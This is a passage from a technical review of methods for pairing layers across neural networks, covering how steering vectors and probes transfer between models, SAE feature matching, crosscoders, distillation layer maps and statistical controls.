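The first kind of map can succeed even for badly mismatched layers. For seven of the concepts, the steering vector is the average difference between the hidden states of paired texts, such as the same question with a "yes" and a "no" answer. With fewer texts than coordinates, least squares can usually reproduce every target hidden state exactly. If F·h_A = h_B for every text, then

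F·v_A = average of F·(h_A for yes − h_A for no) = average of (h_B for yes − h_B for no) = v_B.

The moved vector is then exactly the target's own vector, whichever two layers we pair. For these concepts, the moved vectors and the target's own vector did give very close results. On questions about accepting correction, Llama2's own vector raised the average probability of the desired answer from 63.8% to 91.2%, and both moved vectors raised it to 91.4%. For happiness, the vector is a principal component of the differences instead of their average, so the match may not be exact. But with a perfectly fitting map, we would still compute the moved vector from the target's own differences.

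Only maps learned from unrelated texts, like Sadeghi and Becker's maps from encyclopedia text, test whether a finding transfers. Huang and colleagues also tried leaving out the map between the two Llama models, whose hidden states have the same width. On questions about sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, Llama2 gave the sycophantic answer a probability of 69% without steering. Adding Llama3.1's unmapped vector should have raised this probability but lowered it to 53%. That is close to the 50% expected by chance, so the vector probably just disrupted the model's answers.

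### Pairing by raw index without a map

Tandon (2025), in *Can Abstract Concepts from LLM Improve SLM Performance?*, nonetheless reported gains without any map. He took vectors from three models with 7 or 14 billion parameters and added them to seven smaller or similar-sized models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. He added the vector from layer n of the source to layer n of the target, and added nothing to any extra target layers. He chose one steering strength for all layers, but he tried no other way of pairing them and calls this one suboptimal.

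The vectors came from worked solutions to mathematics and science questions, and were meant to improve accuracy on three tests of such questions. Tandon's results don't support his claim that accuracy increased consistently. Of 63 scores, 36 rose, 24 fell and three stayed the same. If each changed score had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least this uneven would occur about 16% of the time. In 51 cases the change was at most one percentage point.

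The baselines varied much more than that. Without steering, Llama-3.2-1B scored 10.7%, 19.9% and 16.7% on the same mathematics test in three runs, which Tandon attributes mainly to using different machines. The largest gain, from 6.1% to 11.1% for Qwen3-0.6B, is smaller than the gap between the lowest and highest of these runs. He didn't compare the vectors with random ones or with vectors made in the smaller models. He also doesn't explain how he added vectors to models of a different width.

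In his own comparison of two source models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B, he found almost no correlation between their vectors at any pair of layers. That is what we would expect if each model's axes are arbitrary. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) shows that equal width and depth don't solve the problem, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. When probes for trivia questions were moved unchanged from a layer in one model to the same-numbered layer in the other, they scored 0.48, about chance, compared with 0.97 within one model. The score rose to 0.94 when the probes instead took as input each hidden state's similarity to those of 300 shared reference texts.

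Tandon's gains are therefore weak evidence that raw-index pairing works. They may be noise, or almost any small disturbance may sometimes help. Bello and colleagues also paired layers by index but fitted a map between the paired layers, so their results are better evidence that steering can tolerate an imprecise layer choice.

### What tolerance to the wrong layer implies

A linear map can make up for an imprecise pairing. Suppose the target's layer 30 is close to a linear function of its layer 22, so that h₃₀ ≈ R·h₂₂. If F maps the source layer into layer 22, then R·F maps it into layer 30. Least squares will find a map into layer 30 at least as good as R·F on the fitting texts, so the source layer can be paired with either one. Success at layer 30 shows that the target still holds the information there in a linear form, not that layer 30 is the source layer's counterpart.

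Sometimes even the direction stays similar across layers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe at each layer of one model and applied it unchanged at the others. Between layers 26 and 59, a probe trained at any layer worked well at any other. Probes trained at early layers worked poorly at late ones, and vice versa.

The range of usable layers depends on the finding. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, probes were trained separately at each layer, and their scores varied by at most 0.04 across the layers from three eighths of the way through a model to the end. Steering for truthfulness was much more sensitive to the choice of layer. In Gemma, the effect fell from 0.56 at layer 21 to 0.05 at layer 27, so an error of six layers in this 48-layer model would have made even its own vector almost useless. In contrast, Vitenko's vector worked about equally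 well across nine layers of a 36-layer model.

A layer that suits a probe may be useless for steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that a trained probe classified more than 93% of examples correctly at every layer from 0 to 25, while steering at early layers had no effect. The best steering depth also varies between models. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) switched the output language between English and Chinese in four model families, and the most effective relative depths differed substantially. Switching from Chinese to English generally worked over a wider range of layers than the reverse.

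It makes sense to test a transferred steering vector at several target layers, with a separate map for each. For probes past the early layers, an approximate layer match may be enough. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that closer alignment between models' hidden states does not necessarily improve probe transfer. It recommends training a new probe on the target model if the original labelled texts are still available, since this takes few resources.

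The candidate matches for the correctness probe from layer 20 of a 32-layer model were layers 20, 50 and 68 of the 80-layer model. Sadeghi and Becker's most similar probe detects whether a model lacks a correct answer. In Llama, it scored 0.89 a quarter of the way through the model and 0.91 to 0.92 from three eighths of the way onward. If the larger model behaves similarly, layers 50 and 68 should both work slightly better than layer 20, and the probe's accuracy may not show which of those two is the better match.

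## Matching individual features instead of whole layers

Two layers can have a high similarity score even if one of them lacks the feature a probe needs. The missing feature may be at another depth. Once a block writes a feature into the residual stream, it usually stays there until a later block removes it. If one model writes the feature in block 3 and the other writes it in block 12, only the first model has it at layer 5. Alternatively, the second model may lack the feature at every depth. Researchers match features one at a time to tell these cases apart.

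### Pairing features by correlation

The usual procedure starts with a separate SAE for each layer of each model:

1. Run the same tokens through both models and record how active each SAE feature is on every token.
2. Compute the correlation between every feature i in one model and every feature j in the other.
3. Pair each feature with the one it correlates with most.
4. Use the pairs to score the layers.

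The correlation is

r(i, j) = average of (a_i − mean a_i)(b_j − mean b_j) / (s_i · s_j),

where a_i and b_j are the two features' activations on a token and s_i and s_j are their standard deviations. This needs no activation map, because it compares when the features are active and ignores their directions. It does need paired tokens, so the two studies below use models that share a tokenizer.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features separately for each pair of layers. They put the features' dictionary directions into two matrices, one for each model, with paired features in matching rows, and compared the matrices with SVCCA. Each row is a feature instead of an input, so a high score means the two models arrange their features in similar ways.

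Middle layers scored highest. Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, counting from 0, scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs of features. Proportional pairing would match layer 11 with layer 18. *Semantic Convergence*, which compared the same two models, reported a high score for layers 14 and 19, so a map that keeps the layers in order can't include both pairs. The scores seem to identify a broad region of similar middle layers rather than an exact match.

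Random pairing is also too weak a baseline for choosing a layer. Apart from pairs involving layer 0, nearly every pair of layers beat it, even when the two layers were at very different depths.

The 0.70 also describes only some of the features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs whose top five tokens had no keyword in common, and many-to-one matches, where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. For one pair of layers in two small Pythia models, removing the many-to-one matches raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35.

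The Gemma comparison used only 22,500 tokens. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would appear about twice in such a sample, so its best match would depend on about two tokens. Tripling the number of tokens changed the results for the Pythia models little, but a rare feature needs a larger sample, or one chosen to contain it.

They also scored groups of features about one subject. The table shows the results for layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B and layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B.

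| Subject | Features | Score | Score with pairs shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| People and roles | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

The same two layers match twice as well for emotion features as for nature features. For country features, the score isn't clearly above chance (p = 0.07), although they scored 0.72 between two middle layers of the Pythia models. Scores for small groups of features are rough estimates, but someone who wants to move an emotion feature could run this test at each candidate layer and choose the one where emotion features score highest.

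### Letting each feature choose its layer

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, with Mamba-130M, a 24-layer model that uses a running state instead of attention. Both models were trained on the same dataset. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on every layer, ran a million tokens through both models, and looked for each Pythia feature's best match among all 589,824 features from Mamba's 24 layers.

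The best match for a feature in layer l of Pythia was most often near layer 2l of Mamba, as proportional pairing predicts. This result favours proportional pairing over the other two rules only if we count whole layers. For layer 6, proportional pairing then gives layer 12, same-index pairing gives layer 6, and end alignment gives layer 18. But each Pythia layer has two parts, attention and feed-forward, while a Mamba layer does both jobs in one. If we count the parts separately, Pythia has 24 steps, the same as Mamba, and layer l ends after step 2l. All three rules then predict a match at layer 2l of Mamba.

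The reverse search gave slightly different matches. The first seven Mamba layers mostly matched Pythia's first three, although proportional pairing would match only six with those three. Wang and colleagues suggest that Mamba uses a larger share of its layers for simple features than Pythia does.

Two controls show how much of the mismatch comes from the SAEs and how much from the models:

| Where the researchers looked for matches to Pythia's features | Average highest correlation |
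|---|---|
| New SAEs trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs trained on a Pythia model with a different random start | 0.76 |
| SAEs trained on Mamba | 0.74 |

Retraining the SAEs lowers the average from a perfect 1 to 0.81. Retraining the model as well lowers it by another 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowers it by 0.02 more. Most of the drop therefore comes from retraining the SAEs. The effect of switching to Mamba may be somewhat larger than 0.02, because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, and the best match tends to be better when there are more candidates.

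The correlation also depends on the kind of feature. Pairs with a correlation near 1 mostly respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. Pairs that respond to broader themes usually have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features can respond to the same theme but with different strengths on each example. Features in pairs below 0.2 mostly have no clear meaning. Average correlations fall with depth as features become more complex, so a correlation of 0.6 in a late layer may indicate as good a match as 0.9 in an early one.

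To correct for this, Wang and colleagues subtract each feature's highest correlation with the retrained Pythia model from its highest correlation with Mamba. The difference was near zero for more than 60% of features. A large negative value suggests that Mamba lacks the feature, since it was easy to find in the retrained Pythia. Retrained copies rarely exist for large models, but a second SAE trained on the same layer can serve as a control and requires less compute.

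### When the dictionaries disagree

A larger dictionary often divides a feature into more specific ones. Suppose a small dictionary has one general feature for days of the week, active on 7% of tokens, and a larger one has a separate feature for each day, active on 1% each. If all activations are 0 or 1, the seven day features together reproduce the general feature exactly, but each one's correlation with it is only 0.37. The general feature is the best match for all seven, so a filter against many-to-one matches could discard a feature that both models have. Predicting the general feature from several features at once would avoid this problem.

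Lan and colleagues varied the width of their SAEs and found no clear trend in the scores, but they didn't test for this kind of splitting. They did find that differences in training had large effects. Two SAEs with different random starts, trained on the same layers of Pythia-70M, scored 0.38 on average, where identical SAEs would score 1. Two sets of SAEs for the same model, trained on different texts, showed almost no similarity at layers 2 and 4.

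Part of the problem was probably too little training. The researchers trained their own SAEs on 100 million tokens, and only 2–4% of the pairs passed the filters, compared with 20–30% for public SAEs trained on about 8 billion tokens. If two models' layers seem not to match, a useful check is to run the same comparison between two SAEs trained on one of those layers. If that score is also low, the mismatch is weak evidence that the models differ.

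### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder removes the pairing step by training one dictionary on both models. Each entry i has a single activation f_i on a token but two directions, d_i^A for model A and d_i^B for model B. The crosscoder reconstructs the two hidden states as

ĥ_A = Σ f_i · d_i^A and ĥ_B = Σ f_i · d_i^B.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, write the standard loss as the average of

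‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ · Σ f_i · (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖).

The last term keeps most entries inactive. Newer versions drop it and set a fixed limit on how many entries can be active. After training, the lengths of an entry's two directions show which model uses it:

share of A = ‖d_i^A‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖).

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the entry, while a value near 1 means that almost only model A does.

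In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken published the first use of crosscoders to compare models with different architectures. They trained one on 100 million pairs of hidden states from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The crosscoder explained 82% of the variance.

They also used the shared entries to move steering vectors from Llama to Qwen. They took the entries whose Llama directions were most similar to the steering vector, then averaged those entries' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. This method doesn't need a separate map between the two models' activations. In their sample answers, a vector that made Llama sycophantic had a very similar effect on Qwen, though examples can't show how much of the effect survived.

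A standard crosscoder tends to miss features that only one model has. A shared entry reduces the error in both models, while an exclusive entry counts equally toward the limit on active entries but reduces the error in only one. Even among the 500 entries most specific to Llama, the Qwen direction was on average about an eighth as long as the Llama one.

To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the entries for each model. A reserved entry has no direction in the other model, so it doesn't affect that model's reconstruction. In a test with 2,048 artificial concepts, this version found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive.

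In the real models, the reserved entries included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Steering with either entry changed the answers of the model it was reserved for and had almost no effect on the other model's. But most reserved entries did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The findings also varied across the five training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower features about Chinese politics in two or three.

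### Exclusive to a model or to a layer

Researchers must choose which layers to compare before training a crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken chose the middle of each network. For their other pair of models, they joined layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B, which has 24 layers, to layer 16 of a 36-layer DeepSeek model, although proportional pairing would give layer 18. Training one crosscoder took about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Trying all 1,152 pairs of layers in Llama and Qwen would take more than three years on that processor, so this method is only practical once other methods have narrowed down the candidates.

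A feature that appears in only one model may therefore lie at a different depth in the other. To test exclusivity, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map between the models and used it to transfer each feature's direction to the other model. They steered both models and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. The political features received the highest possible score for exclusivity. But if the map joins the same two middle layers, this test can't detect a feature at another depth either. It could also miss a feature that is present at the chosen layer, because steering can fail at a layer where a probe works, as in Sadeghi and Becker's tests on Gemma.

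A more direct check is to train a probe at every layer of the other model to predict when the exclusive feature is active. If the probe fails at the paired layer but works six layers later, the difference is probably one of depth. A working probe doesn't prove that the other model has the same feature, because it might detect texts about Chinese politics without detecting anything that makes the model defend the Party. Jiralerspong and Bricken likewise limit their claim to how Qwen represents the concept and don't suggest that Llama lacks it.

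Crosscoders can find exclusive features even where no real differences exist. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study language change, therefore also trains a "null" crosscoder and accepts the real crosscoder only if it has at least twice as many exclusive features as the null. For layer matching, a useful null would be a crosscoder trained on two nearby layers of the same model, since any exclusive features it found would be due to depth or to the crosscoder's training.

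Entries that look shared are harder to check. Chaudhari and colleagues trained two five-layer language models from scratch, then trained a crosscoder on their third layers. Many entries counted as shared because their directions in the two models had similar lengths, but the cosine similarity between those directions was near zero. They concluded that the standard loss overestimates how much the models share. The low similarity doesn't show this, because even a shared feature would usually have unrelated directions in two independently trained models. Steering both models with the entry and comparing the effects would be more informative.

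### Comparing a layer with a window of layers

*Contravariance Theory* proposes comparing each layer of the shallower network with several neighbouring layers of the deeper one. The score is the share of the shallower layer's units (its individual coordinates) that have a counterpart in any of those deeper-network layers, with no counterpart used twice. Units from the same layer can have counterparts at different depths.

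The theory identifies units by where their outputs bend. In one common type of network, a unit's output is zero until its input passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line. Suppose a block of layers in one network and a longer block in the other have equivalent inputs and equivalent outputs, up to affine maps. Every bend that affects the output of the first block must also occur somewhere in the second. If a single unit in the second block reproduces all the bends of a unit in the first, the two units are the same up to scaling. If several units each reproduce only some of the bends, they share the original unit's role, and the paper calls this a packet match.

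The paper argues that packet matches should be very rare in ordinary networks. Each unit has its own weights, so a match would require several units to reproduce the right bends and also have matching effects on later layers, and nothing in the design ensures this. Packet matches are more plausible where the design ties units together, for example through shared weights in parallel branches or a very narrow layer. The proof assumes exact equivalence and networks without redundant units, and training could in principle favour the exceptional cases.

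For transformers, the paper's results about individual units apply to feed-forward hidden units and, in a modified form, to attention heads. They don't apply to directions in the residual stream, where most SAEs are trained. So the theory doesn't rule out a feature being split among several SAE entries, which a larger dictionary can cause even if the model stays the same, as in the weekday example.

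A window still makes sense for SAE features, because a feature may appear a few layers early or late. It shouldn't be too wide, since more candidates produce higher correlations by chance. For the correctness probe from layer 20 of a 32-layer model, we could start with the SAE features that contribute most to the probe's score and search for them around layer 50 of the 80-layer model. If their best matches lie at layers 46, 50 and 57, no single layer is the counterpart, which is one argument for layer maps that combine several layers, as optimal transport does. But features often persist in the residual stream, so layer 57 may still hold all three and is the first single layer to try.

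## Checking that the layer pairing is responsible for a result

A transfer can succeed even when the layer pairing is wrong. Knowledge distillation provides a clear example. In distillation, researchers train a small "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities, and often the hidden states, of a larger "teacher". Students usually have fewer layers than their teachers, so imitating hidden states requires a layer map.

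### Distillation with the layers in reverse

Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, trained three-layer students to imitate 12-layer language models on six tasks. Their forward map pairs the student's layers with evenly spaced teacher layers, in order. The reverse map pairs early student layers with late teacher layers. The random map shuffles the forward map's teacher layers, and the all-to-one map pairs every student layer with the teacher's middle layer. The training loss is

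loss = output mismatch + λ · Σ distance(A·h_student, h_teacher),

where the sum runs over the paired layers and the matrix A is needed only if the widths differ. Some students started from random weights and others from copies of teacher layers. The table shows accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and BLEU scores for English–Romanian translation, which measure overlap with a reference translation.

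| Layer map | MNLI, random start | MNLI, copied weights | Translation, random start | Translation, copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (outputs only) | 63.2 | 77.4 | 8.0 | 22.4 |
| Forward | 72.5 | 79.7 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| Reverse | 69.3 | 79.2 | 17.2 | 21.6 |
| Random | 71.2 | 79.3 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| All-to-one | 74.0 | 79.4 | 17.2 | 21.9 |

For randomly initialized students, even the reverse map added 6 points on MNLI and more than doubled the translation score. Yu and colleagues conclude that matching hidden states helps but the choice of layers hardly matters. However, on DART, a data-to-text task, every map lowered the score of randomly initialized students from 39 to about 33. The researchers suspect overfitting.

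The choice of layers seems to matter more for students that start with copied weights. Among these students, the forward map scored highest on five of the six tasks, and in translation it was the only map to beat no matching. On MNLI, six-layer students with copied weights scored 83.5 with the forward map, 82.1 to 82.3 with the other maps and 82.1 with none. These differences are small, but they make sense if students whose layers already follow the teacher's order are less able to adapt to a different one. For nine-layer students, no map clearly beat training on outputs alone, either on MNLI or in translation.

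Yu and colleagues attribute the small effect of layer choice to the angle between two teacher layers as seen from the student. If s is the student's hidden state and t₁ and t₂ are the teacher's at two layers, this is the angle between t₁ − s and t₂ − s. They found mostly acute angles on MNLI and in translation, so moving the student toward one teacher layer also moves it toward the other. For example, if s = (0, 0), t₁ = (3, 1) and t₂ = (3, −1), moving s halfway to t₁ reduces its distance to t₂ from 3.2 to 2.1. However, the angles can be acute even if the teacher's layers don't resemble each other. Three unrelated random vectors of equal length in a space with thousands of dimensions are all about equally far apart, so they form angles of about 60 degrees.

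Other distillation experiments suggest that an exact pairing isn't necessary. In *RAIL-KD*, Haidar, Anchuri and colleagues (2021) picked five teacher layers at random in every pass through the data and paired them with the student's layers in order. Their six-layer students averaged 83.2 on the development sets of eight language tasks, compared with 82.7 for a learned weighting of all teacher layers, 82.5 for a fixed map and 81.9 for no matching. On the test sets, the four methods were within 0.6 points of one another. The random layers stayed in order, so these experiments didn't test reversed maps.

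He, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Distiller*, analysed more than 1,300 distillation runs and found a larger role for the layer map. The objective for matching hidden states mattered most of the design choices they varied, and the objective and the layer map had the highest joint importance. The best map may therefore depend on the objective. But they compared only plausible maps (evenly spaced, end-aligned and optimal transport), so they didn't test how much a bad map would hurt results.

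In distillation, the student can adapt to a wrong layer pairing. If its first layer has to imitate a late teacher layer, training can change the student's first layer, and its later layers can learn to use the result. When a finding is moved between frozen models, only the activation map can adapt, so the distillation results don't show that pairing is unimportant for probes or steering vectors. They do suggest comparing a layer map with wrong maps, because a wrong map can also beat a baseline with no matching.

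### Seven controls

| Control | What it rules out | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Try neighbouring layers | Almost any nearby layer would do | Scores stay flat across many layers |
| Shuffle the layer map | The gain comes from using several layers or a flexible activation map | The shuffled map does nearly as well |
| Replace one network with an untrained one | The inputs or the architecture create the similarity | The score stays high |
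| Mismatch the inputs | Chance, or a search over many layer pairs, explains the score | Shuffled inputs often score as high as the real ones |
| Use a second similarity measure | The match reflects a quirk of one measure | The best match moves to a distant layer |
| Use a second dataset | The match depends on one set of inputs | The best match moves to a distant layer |
| Make a probe or vector in the target | The transfer loses much of the original effect | The target's own version does much better |

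For the correctness probe, the first control is to test layers 20, 50 and 68 of the 80-layer model and several layers between them. Each layer needs its own activation map, fitted on the same texts and tuned the same way. If every layer from 40 to 70 works equally well, much as nearby layers did for Vitenko's steering vector, the result supports that range rather than layer 50 in particular.

Shuffling makes sense only when there are several pairs of layers. The activation maps have to be refitted for the shuffled pairs. Otherwise, the score could fall just because the old maps no longer fit. Random orders are a weak test when there are few layers. With three layers, one order in six is the original, so the reverse order is more informative. In Shah and Khosla's language models, shuffling the layers lowered the score by only about 5%.

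### Untrained networks and mismatched inputs

Similar inputs tend to produce similar hidden states even in a network that has learned nothing. Cui, Kumar and colleagues showed this with 20 small photos in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022). They made two random networks by adding large random noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. The first layers of these two networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on similar photos.

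Cui and colleagues correct for this by removing the similarity of the inputs themselves. Let K be a layer's table of similarities between every two inputs, and K⁰ the same table for the raw images. They compute

K − α·K⁰,

with α chosen by regression to remove as much of K⁰ as possible, and then calculate CKA from what remains. The random pair's score fell to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72. In a larger test, they compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. At the fourth of eight blocks, the corrected score was higher than for random networks in all 50 cases, while ordinary CKA was higher in at most 28% of them. In the last four blocks, neither measure did so in more than 4% of cases, perhaps because networks trained on different photos really do differ there.

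Using an untrained network as a control can also give a reassuring result. In Yenugula's Pythia comparison, CKA fell almost to zero with this control. The result depends on the architecture, layer and inputs, so it's worth running the control at the same layers as the real comparison.

Mismatching the inputs shows how high a score can get by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that chance CKA grows roughly with the number of coordinates d divided by the number of inputs n. For two unrelated layers whose coordinates all vary equally, it is about d/(n + d). With 4,096 coordinates, that is 0.67 for 2,048 texts and 0.04 for 100,000 tokens. Real hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance scores are usually lower.

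Searching for the best pair of layers raises the chance score further. For networks with 32 and 42 layers, the highest of 1,344 chance scores will be well above their average. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply the shuffle to the search as well:

1. Shuffle the inputs of one network, using the same order at all its layers.
2. Compute the whole similarity matrix and record its highest score.
3. Repeat this K times.
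4. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real highest score) / (K + 1).

Earlier studies had reported that vision and language models become more alike as they grow. After this correction, the trend largely disappeared for global measures such as CKA, but significant agreement between nearest neighbours remained.

Shuffling the inputs can show that two layers have something in common, but a score can easily pass this test even if the pairing is wrong. In Gabriel and colleagues' comparison of five language models, the last layers shared nearest neighbours 50 to 65 times as often as expected by chance. Agreement was significant at every depth they tested, including the embedding, where shared words are enough to explain it. Showing that two layers match each other best requires comparing them with other layers too.

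Steering vectors need a different shuffle if the activation map is fitted on the concept's own texts, as it was for Huang and colleagues, because such a map can reproduce the target model's own vector for any pair of layers. We can shuffle the "yes" texts among themselves and the "no" texts among themselves before fitting the map. The "yes" and "no" averages don't change, so a perfectly fitting map gives the same moved vector, even though the paired hidden states no longer come from the same texts. If the moved vector still works after this shuffle, its success is not evidence about the layers.

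### Other measures, other data and the target's own probe

The second similarity measure should differ in kind from the first. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models and found that linear CKA, CKA with an RBF kernel, and the correlation between the models' tables of distances largely agreed. Agreement between such closely related measures adds little evidence. The results of Gröger and colleagues suggest that a measure based on nearest neighbours is a better check on CKA. If two measures disagree, the second one may be at fault, and Kornblith and colleagues' layer-identification test can help decide which to trust.

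Ciernik and colleagues also calculated CKA for every pair of models on each of 23 image datasets, then correlated the scores between datasets. The strength of these correlations depended mainly on how the models had been trained, and much less on architecture or size. Scores were most consistent for models trained without labels, and varied most for pairs with moderate similarity. The study used one layer per model, so it doesn't show how often the best layer match would change between datasets.

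A dataset in which two features always appear together can create a match. Klabunde and colleagues note that CKA can then overestimate similarity, because the networks may rely on those features to different extents. Something like this may have happened in Wolfram and Schein's ice-climbing example. Many of the texts near the climbing notice in both layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Repeating the comparison without such endings would show whether the layers share anything more. Wolfram and Schein found no such surface feature for the match between layers 30 and 40.

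Gabriel and colleagues repeated their comparison on a second set of texts. The last layers' distance rankings agreed almost equally well both times. They also found that neither text length nor rare words explained much of the agreement.

Training a probe directly on the target helps show why a moved probe fails. If the target's own probe works at the chosen layer but the moved probe doesn't, the layer holds the information and the activation map has failed to carry it over. If both fail, another layer may be better. If the target's own probe works equally well at every layer, a moved probe's success is weak evidence for the pairing. For steering, the comparison should include the target's own vector at its best layer, since the paired layer may steer poorly, as it did for Qwen's sentiment vector.

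### Concepts that form at different depths

Even a pairing that passes these controls for one concept may be wrong for another. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measured how strongly seven concepts separate at each layer of 35 language models. For each concept, he compared texts that express it with texts that don't. The separation at a layer is

S = ‖mean of A − mean of B‖ / √(½ (spread of A + spread of B)),

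where A and B are the hidden states for the two sets of texts and the spread is the total variance within each set. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, negation was most separate 27% of the way through the model and credibility 94% of the way through. The other five concepts peaked between 44% and 52%.

These differences wouldn't matter for proportional pairing if each concept peaked at the same relative depth in every model. Henry tested a weaker condition, that concepts peak in the same order in every model. He correlated the order in each of 29 models with the average order, and the median correlation was only 0.05 (1 would mean the same order). But many concepts had more than one peak, and he had picked the main one using a score that combines height, width and other properties. Picking the tallest peak instead raised the median to 0.43, so the evidence for a shared order depends heavily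 on how a concept's depth is defined.

Concepts had an average of 2.2 regions of separation per model. For example, the separation for causation peaked at 3%, 12% and 72% of the way through OPT-2.7B. Where a concept had an early and a late peak, the directions at the two peaks had average cosine similarities of only 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. A probe from the early peak may therefore need a different target layer than one from the late peak.

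Henry predicts that after a rotation between two models, directions from early layers should align better with early-layer directions than with late-layer ones, and late-layer directions with late-layer ones. The first version of his paper, in May 2026, reported that all 563 trials supported this. The August version withdrew that verdict and left the prediction untested, because a proper test needs better controls. Whether such a match would be specific to the concept is also unresolved, since directions for an unrelated concept from the same layers might align just as well.

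The peaks also shift when the data changes. Henry reports that in a test on four models, replacing texts written by one language model with texts from 14 models shifted the peaks by a median of about 9.4 percentage points of depth. In an 80-layer model, that would be seven or eight layers.

Different kinds of information in the same input can also follow different paths through a model. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) studied how two vision-language models, with 28 and 36 layers, read values from bar charts. They changed one part of a chart, then replaced the hidden states for that part at a single layer with those from the original chart. If the model favoured the original answer again, the hidden states for that part still affected the answer at that layer.

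In both models, the legend's hidden states lost their effect at an earlier relative depth than those for bar height and the axis scale. The pattern for the labels under the bars differed between the models, so relative depth may work as a guide for the legend but not for the labels. Legend information was still present in the middle layers, where replacing the hidden states of the question words that name the series could restore the original answer. The right token to compare can therefore change with depth too.

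### Vision transformers and ResNets

The clearest mismatch in relative depth is between ResNets and vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them like tokens. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared the two using CKA, and its layer counts included layers inside the blocks, such as normalization. The first half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the first quarter of the transformer's, and the second half resembled roughly the next third. The transformer's last layers weren't very similar to any ResNet layer.

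Proportional pairing would match the middle of the ResNet with the middle of the transformer, which is about twice as deep as these results suggest. Both proportional pairing and end alignment would also match the last layers of the two networks. An order-preserving map could capture this uneven correspondence, but if it has to assign a ResNet layer to every transformer layer, it will also match the last transformer layers, which have no counterpart in the ResNet.

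Raghu and colleagues trace part of the difference to attention. A ResNet's early layers combine information only from nearby parts of an image, while a transformer can use the whole image from its first block. To test this explanation, they grouped the attention heads in the first block by how far across the image they attended. The heads that attended to nearby parts were most similar to the ResNet's early layers, and similarity fell steadily as the distance grew. The transformer's last layers probably match no ResNet layer because they mainly change a special classification token, which the ResNet lacks.

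The pattern depends on training as well as architecture. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (Zhu, Chen and Yang, 2023) compared a small vision transformer with a ResNet-18, both trained from scratch on three small datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the pattern disappeared, and the transformer was much less accurate than the ResNet (81% against 93% on CIFAR-10). On photos of house numbers, where both were about 95% accurate, part of the pattern remained, but the transformer needed more layers than before to reach similar hidden states.

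Zhu and colleagues judged the patterns by eye. Their transformer also had only six blocks, so depth could account for some of the change. The amount of training data is another likely cause. Raghu and colleagues found that with less data, the early attention layers of their larger transformers didn't learn to focus on nearby parts of the image, which would make them less like the early layers of a ResNet. So a layer map measured on one pair of trained networks may not fit the same two architectures after training on different data.
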